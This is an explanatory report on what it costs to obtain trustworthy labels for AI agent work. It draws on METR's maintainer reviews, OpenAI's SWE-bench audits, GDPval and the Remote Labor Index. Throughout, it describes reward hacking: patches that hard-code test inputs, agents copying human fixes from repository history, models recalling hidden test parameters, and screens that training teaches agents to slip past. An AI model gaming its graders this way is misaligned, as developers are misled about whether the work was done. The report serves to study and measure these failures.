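# The cost of trustworthy outcome labels for open-ended AI tasks

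## Why a training grader needs a stronger label to check it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and scoring. The system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal weights to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies use this method to train agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps by running code, clicking through websites or editing files. A training run produces far more attempts than people could read, so the companies use software to score them. The software may run tests, compare a figure with the correct one, or have a second language model mark the attempt against a rubric. This automatic process is the *training grader*. It only approximates the *intended outcome*, which is the result the developers want.

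A coding agent shows how the two can differ. For an article in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. In the typical coding task they describe, the agent receives a software repository at a fixed point in its history, with a bug and some failing tests. When the agent has finished, the grader runs the tests and records a pass or a fail. The training algorithm then compares many attempts at the same bug. If a few of 64 attempts pass, it shifts the agent towards what those few did. If all 64 get the same result, the algorithm has no difference to learn from, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the agent solves at least 2–3% of the time.

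The tests often come from the programmer who first fixed the bug. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, use the public task collection SWE-rebench as a guide to how AI companies probably build such tasks. SWE-rebench starts from 450,000 code changes proposed on GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the fix, every such test passes after it, and no test that passed earlier breaks. Only 21,336 changes, fewer than one in twenty, pass all the filters. *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, sets a similar minimum requirement that the grader give the starting state a 0 and a reference solution a 1.

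Those conditions check a grader only on the untouched code and one known solution. Nearly all of the agent's attempts are neither of these, so *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage to test whether the grader captures the instruction. Suppose the coding agent writes a patch that returns the expected answers for the inputs that the tests use but leaves the bug in place for every other input. This is a *false pass*, an attempt that the training grader accepts although the agent did not achieve the intended outcome. A *false fail* is an attempt that achieves the intended outcome but that the grader rejects, for instance because the tests expect an error message in the original programmer's wording.

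### Telling two aims apart

Even if the tests pass exactly when the bug is gone, on every attempt at every training task, an agent could aim either to fix bugs or to make tests pass, fixing bugs only as a means to that. Both aims earn the same score, so training can't favour one over the other. The difference matters only later, when someone gives the agent a job where the tests are sparse or missing.

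A *decorrelated episode* is a training attempt in which the grader's verdict doesn't match whether the agent achieved the intended outcome, so it is either a false pass or a false fail. Both do harm if left uncorrected. A false pass is rewarded like any other pass, and the algorithm reinforces whatever produced it. If the agent passed by *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, it will do more of it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking first among the qualities of a good task. One of their examples is an agent that finds the real fix in later commits in the repository's history. Copying that fix does remove the bug, so "the bug is gone" only loosely describes what the developers wanted.

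Developers cannot detect any of this from the scores, since a false pass and a true pass get the same score. They need a *stronger label*, which is a judgement of the outcome that is right more often than the training grader's, especially where that grader errs. For the coding agent, the obvious source is an *expert audit*, in which an experienced engineer reads the patch, reproduces the bug by hand and decides whether it is fixed. With that judgement, developers can reverse the reward on a false pass, drop the attempt or repair the tests.

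Researchers disagree about whether agents come to aim at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward, and argues that the usual training methods will not produce one by default. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was attending to rubbish, so reward strengthens its habits about rubbish. Others argue that training favours whatever scores highest, and that an agent that pursues the score should do at least as well as any other. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes with it, and that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness. He concedes that agents will probably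 have weaker, secondary values around reward, that training on many unlike tasks might reinforce the one motive that is useful in all of them, and that he had not analysed agents that start out as pretrained language models, as today's coding agents do. The case for stronger labels does not depend on settling this dispute. Even if Turner is right, training selects for what goes with reward, which includes passing the tests, and in a false pass the agent is rewarded for passing the tests without having done the task.

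### What makes one label better than another

Sources of stronger labels can be compared on five measures. The simplest is price, which is the cost of one judgement, mostly for expert time. *Label delay* is the time between the end of an attempt and a trustworthy judgement of it. An engineer can audit a patch the next day, but a fault that shows only under heavy use may take months to appear. By then the company may have finished training the model that wrote the patch and started on its successor.

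Because false passes are rare, a reviewer who is right 98% of the time is much less useful than that figure suggests. Suppose 5,000 patches passed their tests, but 100 of them leave the bug in place. An engineer catches all 100 but also mistakenly rejects 2% of the sound patches, which is another 98. Nearly half of the patches labeled as false passes are then good work, and training on those labels would punish the agent for fixing bugs. A reviewer may also share the grader's errors. An engineer who approves patches after a glance at the passing test results will usually be right, but the review adds no information beyond the tests.

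A source's range is the set of tasks for which it can supply labels. Its resistance to being trained against is the easiest measure to overlook. When developers use a stronger label in training, it becomes part of the grader, and training then rewards the agent for satisfying the label even if it hasn't done the task. The label's accuracy on old attempts may therefore not carry over to new ones.

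*Task length*, the time a skilled human would need for the task, affects most of these. An engineer may be able to check a one-line fix in minutes, but a week's work by an agent takes longer to read and has more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

### The cost of finding a disagreement

The simplest way to collect false passes is to audit a random sample of accepted attempts. If each audit costs *c* and a fraction *d* of accepted attempts are false passes, an auditor must check an average of 1/*d* attempts to find one false pass, at a cost of *c*/*d*.

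If an audit costs $150 and the false-pass rate is 2%, finding one false pass costs $150 / 0.02 = $7,500, and finding 100 costs about $750,000. The $150 covers about an hour of specialist time. Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI models, pays poets $150 an hour, according to the summary of a January 2026 interview with its founder in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about RL*. The 2% is an assumption. At an hour per audit, finding 100 false passes also takes 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of one person's full-time work. Other prices and rates give the following cost for each false pass found.

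| Price of one audit | 20% are false passes | 2% are false passes | 0.2% are false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $75 | $750 | $7,500 |
| $150 | $750 | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| $1,500 | $7,500 | $75,000 | $750,000 |

The grader improves from left to right across the table, and its remaining mistakes become more expensive to find. Tasks get longer from top to bottom. A company that trains agents on longer tasks with better tests moves both right and down the table.

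Unlike the cheaper methods, random audit finds errors in proportion to how often they occur, including kinds that nobody had thought of, so it also measures *d*. Measuring *d* takes far fewer checks than collecting enough errors to train on. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a study of training on open-ended tasks, reports hand-checks of more than 500 randomly chosen examples from its automatic checking and scoring steps. At a 2% error rate, a sample of 500 would contain about ten errors, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate but far too few to train on.

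A screen, meaning any cheap check that flags suspicious attempts for audit, lowers the cost of finding false passes. It could be a program that looks for edits to the test files or a language model that reads the patch. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accepted attempts are false passes, and a screen flags 500 attempts, including 100 of the false passes. Auditing those 500 costs $75,000, or $750 per false pass found, which is a tenth of what it would cost with random audits.

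Screening costs little per attempt, but it has to cover every attempt. *Features as Rewards* estimates the cost of having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each attempt, with web searches, for the first 300 steps of a training run. At 32,768 attempts a step and $35 per thousand searches, the searches alone would cost about $344,000. The study's own method, which takes its reward from features inside a model, used about $3,800 of computing time over the same number of steps. At the search price of 3.5 cents an attempt, screening 10,000 attempts would add only $350 to the $75,000.

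The other 100 false passes are among the 9,500 attempts that the screen did not flag, and finding them still takes random audits, at about $14,250 for each one found. They also differ in kind from the false passes that the screen caught. A screen for edited test files, for example, will miss a patch that memorises the tests' inputs. If the developers then train the agent on what the screen caught, the agent loses the habits that the screen detects and keeps the rest. Flags become rarer, which looks like progress, but a larger share of the false passes escapes the screen.

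Developers can also build decorrelated episodes on purpose instead of searching for them. If the builder of a task already knows the right answer and where the grader is weak, nobody has to audit the attempt to learn the outcome. A task in *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) happens to show how. AutoGym is an Amazon system that generates tasks and fixes the correct solution before it builds the environment. In this task, the agent must find out whether a manufacturer's Asia-Pacific metals suppliers deliver on time often enough. The true rate is 81.25% (78 of 96 deliveries), and the company's policy requires 90%. A second policy, planted as a distractor, sets 85% for a different measure. AutoGym's grader requires the agent to use the right policy. A grader that checked only the verdict would accept an agent that used the wrong one, since 81.25% falls short of both figures. That attempt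 would be a false pass, and the builder's records would identify it without an expert.

The cost then shifts from searching to construction, and machine construction is cheap. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a system for training agents, spent an average of $4.36 and 16.1 minutes to generate a task with a grader that had been through rounds of trial and repair. A task without such a grader took $0.86 and 5.2 minutes. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a set of 40 test tasks for personal assistants in which human annotators review every accepted task, reports $35 to $40 and one to two hours per task. At $40 each, a hundred tasks cost $4,000, far less than $750,000.

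The comparison makes construction look somewhat better than it is. These builders were trying to make the grader and the outcome agree, and a task meant to make them disagree needs a convincing flaw as well as a reliable record of the truth. An agent that never falls for the flaw produces no disagreement, and an agent that recognises the set-up may behave well only in that task. The main limitation is that somebody has to think of a flaw before building it into an episode. Random audit is the only one of these methods that can find flaws nobody anticipated, so a sensible developer would probably pay for some of it even with a large stock of built episodes.

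### What ordinary training tasks cost

$7,500 for one false pass is expensive compared with the usual price of a training task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, with $20,000 possible but rare, and two founders said exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The agent's environment is often a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of a website at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000, though a single replica can support hundreds of tasks.

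Newer figures are mixed, but prices have risen at the top of the market. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese write-up of a podcast recorded in July 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, AI companies pay more than $10,000 for a single first-rate coding task, and their combined budgets for such data exceed $10 billion this year. These are an analyst firm's estimates, reported second-hand. Jerry Wu, whose company Halluminate sells finance tasks to AI labs, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the complexity of its environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. Wu has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the rise in prices.

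At the low end, software now builds environments for very little money. *WebAnything* (2026) reports a mean model cost of about $2.63 for each website environment its agents built. Of the 85 sites in that batch, 59 passed, so each usable one cost closer to $3.75. These figures leave out browser time and some unpriced calls. Even so, they are far below $20,000.

Computing time is the other large cost. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) puts it at about $2,400 over the life of a task, assuming 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) per attempt, $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts per training run and five runs that reuse the task. Mechanize, a company that sells expensive tasks, made this projection in August 2025 for a year ahead. At the costs of that time, the total was roughly $500. An estimate quoted on the blog of Redwood Research,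 an AI safety organisation, is lower, at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. It assumes $0.10 to $1 per attempt, compared with $7.50 in Mechanize's projection. The gap is partly due to Mechanize's use of the retail price of tokens, which includes a mark-up over what the companies themselves pay for computing.

Even at Mechanize's high figure for the cost of an attempt, a $150 audit costs twenty times as much as the attempt it checks. Auditing all 320 attempts at one task would cost $48,000, on top of $2,400 for computing and perhaps $2,000 for the task.

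## Project maintainers review agent code that passed its tests

Maintainers are the developers who run an open-source software project. They read each proposed change (a pull request) and decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, hired four maintainers to review patches written by agents (METR, 2026). Most of the patches had already passed their tests.

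The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Companies use the benchmark to measure models, but its grader works like the coding grader described above, so a study of the grader's mistakes is also relevant to training.

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. Between them they reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the 31 that had failed for a small separate check on whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for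 any rejection, and recorded how long each review took. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

Hiding who wrote the code matters because knowing the author can affect a reviewer's judgement. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research in which a contributor's reputation affected whether their code was accepted. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers were less willing to accept a change that had passed its automatic checks if an AI had written it. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. METR concedes that its blinding was imperfect, since agents have recognisable habits and a maintainer might remember a patch from their own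 project.

### How many passing patches the maintainers rejected

After METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with human work, the agents' average score was 24.2 percentage points higher under the tests than under the maintainers' review (standard error 2.7). Without that adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

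Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many issues where earlier patches had failed them, but those patches still failed on code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved code quality. GPT-5 did markedly worse on quality than the Claude models.

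Whether all of these are false passes depends on the intended outcome. A clumsy patch that removes the bug is a true pass if the developers only want the bug gone, but a false pass if they want a patch the project would merge. The tests only check behaviour, so part of the 24-point gap comes from qualities the tests do not cover.

The evidence that the gap between maintainer and test scores is widening is much weaker. Scores from maintainer review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, a difference significant only at the 10% level (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores. Entropic Thoughts, a blog, reanalysed the merge rates, found that a flat line predicts them better than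 a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued that if capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly.

METR cautions that the gap does not show that agents are incapable of mergeable work, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also remove many of the maintainers' complaints. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since. The maintainers worked without the tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request, and METR instead told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader. Some may therefore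 have been less inclined to look for functional errors, in which case the study undercounts the false passes of most interest here.

### The maintainers' own error rate

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. So a maintainer's verdict is a noisy label even for previously approved work.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or more. Standards may also have changed since the original merge, and some of the merged patches may not have been very good. The 68% is also imprecise. With 47 patches, a standard 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

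METR's adjustment divides the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68. The study's counts and the raw gap imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agent patches that had passed the tests. If the rate was 38%, the adjusted share of sound patches is 0.38 / 0.68, or about 56%. This assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the sound share would be about 48%.

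For a developer who wants to train on the labels, errors in individual labels matter more than the average. On METR's assumptions, about 148 of the 265 passing patches were sound and 117 were not. The maintainers would reject all 117 and 32% of the sound ones, another 47. So 47 of the 164 patches marked as false passes, or 29%, would be sound. The adjustment corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify the sound patches that were rejected.

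Asking maintainers only whether a patch fixes the issue, rather than whether they would merge it, would probably produce fewer such mistakes because it leaves less room for taste. The rating of progress from 0 to 100% also gives more information than a yes or no, since it distinguishes a patch that needs a variable renamed from one that does nothing useful.

### What one review costs

METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It did not publish the hourly rate or the review times it collected, so any cost per label is an estimate.

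METR's other work with open-source developers gives a range for the reviewers' wage. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR cut the pay in its productivity experiments from $150 an hour to $50. The size of the tasks is a rough guide to how long a review takes. According to Epoch AI, a skilled engineer would need less than an hour to fix about nine in ten SWE-bench Verified issues. The human patches in METR's sample change about 17 lines on average. Half an hour to read the issue, the surrounding code and the patch seems a reasonable guess.

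If that guess is right, a label costs $75 at the higher wage and $25 at the lower one. All 343 reviews, including those of the human patches, would cost about $25,700 or $8,600. The lower wage may have a drawback, because Becker and colleagues believe it changed which developers took part in their experiment.

Reviewing the 265 passing patches at $75 each costs about $19,900, or $170 for each of the 117 unsound ones. That is far below the $7,500 in the earlier example, which assumed that 2% of accepted attempts are false passes. The rate here is about 44% because the patches are meant to be mergeable, and the tests check only part of what that requires. Counting only functional errors would lower the rate and raise the cost of finding each one.

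Maintainers are also scarce. METR found its four maintainers by cold email, and they cover three of the benchmark's 12 projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. People running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their main worry about AI-assisted work. An AI company that wanted thousands of labels from maintainers would compete with their projects for their time, and $75 may then be too low.

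### Second and third opinions

The usual remedy for a noisy judgement is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose each maintainer accepts a good patch with probability *p* = 0.68 and maintainers err independently. A majority of three accepts the patch if all three do, with probability *p*³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The total is 0.314 + 0.444 = 0.758. Three reviews cost three times as much as one and remove only a quarter of the wrongful rejections. In the example above, the share of good work among the patches marked as false passes would fall from 29% to just under 24%.

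Even this is optimistic, because the reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Maintainers of one project share its conventions, so most of them will object to a good patch that breaks those conventions. Suppose that 60% of good patches follow the conventions and each reviewer has a 90% chance of accepting them, while the other 40% don't and each reviewer has a 35% chance of accepting those. One reviewer still accepts 68% of good patches. The table compares this case with independent errors, using the $75 estimate.

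| Reviewers per patch | Price | Good patches accepted, independent errors | Good patches accepted, shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | $225 | 76% | 70% |
| 5 | $375 | 81% | 69% |
| 11 | $825 | 90% | 66% |

When reviewers share standards, a larger panel eventually does worse than a single reviewer. It becomes nearly certain to accept the easy patches and increasingly certain to reject the unconventional ones, so its acceptance rate falls towards 60%. The 60/40 split is invented, but any group of good patches that most reviewers dislike has the same effect. METR did not measure how much its maintainers agreed, because it divided the scikit-learn patches between the two reviewers instead of giving both the same ones.

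The prejudice against AI-written code is a shared error of this kind. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found no evidence that it varied with reviewing experience, so having a panel of senior engineers vote would probably not remove it. Hiding from reviewers whether AI wrote the code costs less than a panel and addresses the cause of the prejudice.

Using several reviewers per patch would also be far from normal practice. Raida and Hou, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined 25,264 agent-written pull requests from mid-2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that a single developer reviewed and edited the code in 78.9% of them. Projects merged 81.2% of the single-reviewer requests and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These merge decisions cost an AI company nothing, but they are weaker labels than METR's. The reviewer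 has often requested the patch and fixed it before merging, so a merge does not show that the agent's own version was good.

A developer with a fixed budget could use confidence ratings, such as the 1 to 10 scores METR's maintainers gave for each decision, to pay for a second review only where the first reviewer was unsure. That would help with close calls, but not with mistakes that reviewers share and are confident about.

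### Patches thirty times as long

METR had run a smaller comparison on harder work the year before, described in *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The developers' patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study.

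The agent passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 of the 18 issues, and left out the other three for lack of time. None of the 15 patches was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four of those lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

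One of those issues shows why longer patches can be hard to label. The task was to write a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. The agent's version also returned the array, the human version returned nothing, and neither the instructions nor the tests specified what it should return. The two versions also treated missing elements differently, and the reviewer was unsure which behaviour was right. More time with the patch would not have helped, because the intended outcome was unclear. There can be more questions like this in a 500-line patch than in a 17-line one.

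In several runs, the agent found the original human fix on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, then checked the remaining runs on the same issues by hand and found a few more cases. The patch alone may not reveal such copying, so to catch it a reviewer also has to read the record of what the agent did, which is longer for larger tasks.

Longer tasks probably take more time to review, though it is less clear from the two studies that they also produce more false passes. Neither study published review times, so the increase has not been measured. Scaling review time by lines of code would certainly exaggerate it. Half an hour for 17 lines would imply about 15 hours for 500, but the original developers wrote such patches in 1.3 hours. Many of the added lines are also tests and documentation, which are quicker to read than a subtle fix.

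The fall from roughly half of the passing patches to none also cannot be attributed to length, because the studies differed in other ways. The earlier study had only four passing patches, all from one model, and no human baseline. Its reviewers were not maintainers of the projects and knew that an agent had written the code. They also marked patches down for missing tests, while METR told the maintainers in the later study to ignore missing tests. METR says the results are not strictly comparable.

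The 2026 study offers a little evidence on task length, from a single benchmark. METR estimated how long a task takes a human when each model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Few issues in the benchmark are long, so the estimates rely on a good deal of extrapolation, and METR is confident only that the difference is large.

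### Auditing the tests instead of the patches

An engineer can also check whether the tests themselves would accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

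Most of these faults produce false fails. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one set of tests for pylint, a code checker, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the agent saw a description of only one.

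The audit started from problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find many false passes, and its 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. METR had checked failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one, but that sample was small and not random.

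Expert panels can also miss these faults. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove this kind of fault, but at least 82 faulty problems still got through. The later engineers had the advantage of knowing where to look, because a strong model had repeatedly failed.

In training, an over-strict test wastes good attempts and also teaches the agent to guess what the tests expect, because only attempts that happen to use the required function name earn the reward. The agent can sometimes remember what the tests expect from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of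 Django, the project it was working on.

The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, shows false passes more clearly. It covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer problems. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each one, while AI agents investigated the same tasks in parallel and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), compared with 200 (27.4%) in the agent-assisted review. The problems included over-strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

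The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, the models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Only some of those passes will be good work that a lax test happened to accept. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

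Auditing tests is much cheaper than reviewing every patch when a company makes many attempts at the same problem. At the $75 estimated above, six reviews of a problem cost $450 before any re-checking. A company that makes 320 training attempts at the problem pays about $1.40 per attempt, compared with $75 to have a maintainer read each patch. Every later attempt also benefits once the tests are repaired. But the audit only establishes that a wrong patch could pass, so someone still has to review the patches to find out which wrong ones did.

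The agent-assisted review was probably cheaper still, but it did worst on the faults that let bad work through. The engineers named low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The engineers may have been too quick to find fault, since they also gave more labels per task. If they were right, a company that relied on the cheaper review would have missed more than half of the tasks where false passes are easiest to get.

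## Professionals grade AI-made reports, spreadsheets and designs

A valuation spreadsheet or a set of floor plans has no tests to run, so somebody has to open the files and decide whether a client would accept them. Three projects have paid professionals to help judge AI work that would take a person hours or days. In OpenAI's GDPval and in the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, people compare each piece of AI work with a human professional's. For Mercor's APEX-Agents, experts wrote down in advance what a correct answer must contain, and a language model grades the work. All three are benchmarks, but a company could use either method to buy stronger labels for training on such work.

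### Comparing the agent's work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and property brokers. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation were hired as graders. Each grader read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and explained the ranking. Graders could sometimes guess the source of the work because Grok occasionally named itself.

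The professionals estimated that these tasks take 404 minutes on average, and colleagues checked their estimates. Grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes. At median US wages, doing the task costs $361 and grading it costs $86. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that such experienced people cost more than the median, and at the $150 an hour used earlier, one judgement costs about $270. They collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. If every comparison took as long as the first, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours, though graders are probably quicker on tasks they have graded before.

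Review on this scale uses up most of the time the AI saves. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times faster than the professionals. If a professional has to review each result and redo the task whenever GPT-5's version is worse, the work gets done only 1.12 times faster than without AI.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a grading as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two experts' scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both experts chose a winner by coin toss. If there are no ties, one piece of work really is better, and experts make mistakes independently, then two experts who are each right with probability *a* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Setting this equal to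 0.708 gives an *a* of about 0.82.

OpenAI's automatic grader, a version of GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than the experts agreed with each other. On the same assumptions, the grader would err in about 26% of comparisons and a single expert in 18%. The grader did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, and it still recommends human experts.

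A comparison with human work may also be the wrong training label for a developer who wants usable work, because output that loses the comparison can still be usable. OpenAI had additional experts rate GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". The experts called the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings and preferred GPT-5's version in 23%.

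### Longer projects that took less time to grade

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already done them for clients. Typical projects are product animations, architectural drawings and web games. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), and the average price was $633. Three evaluators, a mix of trained workers and subject experts, compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the majority verdict counts.

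An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, about a tenth of the time it takes to evaluate a GDPval task, although the projects are four times as long.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person to do the task | 6.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average time for one grading | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Grading hours per hour of task length | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Cost of one grading at $150 an hour | $273 | $29 |
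| Agreement between graders | 70.8% | 94.4% |

The gap is mostly due to the instructions and the quality of the work. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to take at most 20 minutes and to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Most of the work had obvious faults. Nearly 18% included corrupted files and 36% was incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. An evaluator can reject such work at once, but has to check all of a plausible set of floor plans before accepting it. GDPval's graders ranked work that was much closer in quality.

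So these figures can't show how grading time grows with task length. That would require grading times for short and long tasks of the same kind, judged to the same standard. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as AI work improves. If evaluations came to need GDPval's 0.27 hours per hour of task length, one evaluator would spend nearly eight hours on an average project. Three evaluators at $150 an hour would cost about $3,500, more than five times what the client paid.

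The 94.4% agreement is close to what chance could produce, because the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random, without opening a file, would agree on 94.2% of them (0.97² + 0.03²). Other checks give better reasons to trust the verdicts. Staff re-examined all the work that the evaluators had accepted, and two of the authors re-graded 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. In separate comparisons between two AI agents, which took 17.4 minutes each, evaluators chose the same one of three possible answers 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

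The best agent's score has since risen from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the new record to Anthropic's Fable 5, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. People still judge every piece of work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. At a 16% acceptance rate, random verdicts would agree only 73% of the time, so a high agreement figure would now be stronger evidence that the grading is reliable. But staff who re-examine every acceptance now have nearly 40 to check for the best agent, up from about six.

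### A rubric that experts write once

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics before settling on overall judgements. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Rubrics work better for tasks with definite answers. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing emails, spreadsheets and reports. The experts then wrote 480 tasks for an agent to complete using those files. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the diluted earnings per share in a dated report.

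Each task has between one and ten criteria, four on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash marks each criterion separately as met or not met. Experts estimated that the tasks take 1.82 hours on average. Experts who had not worked on the tasks redid 96 of them and needed an average of 1.37 hours per task, compared with the 1.70 hours estimated for those 96.

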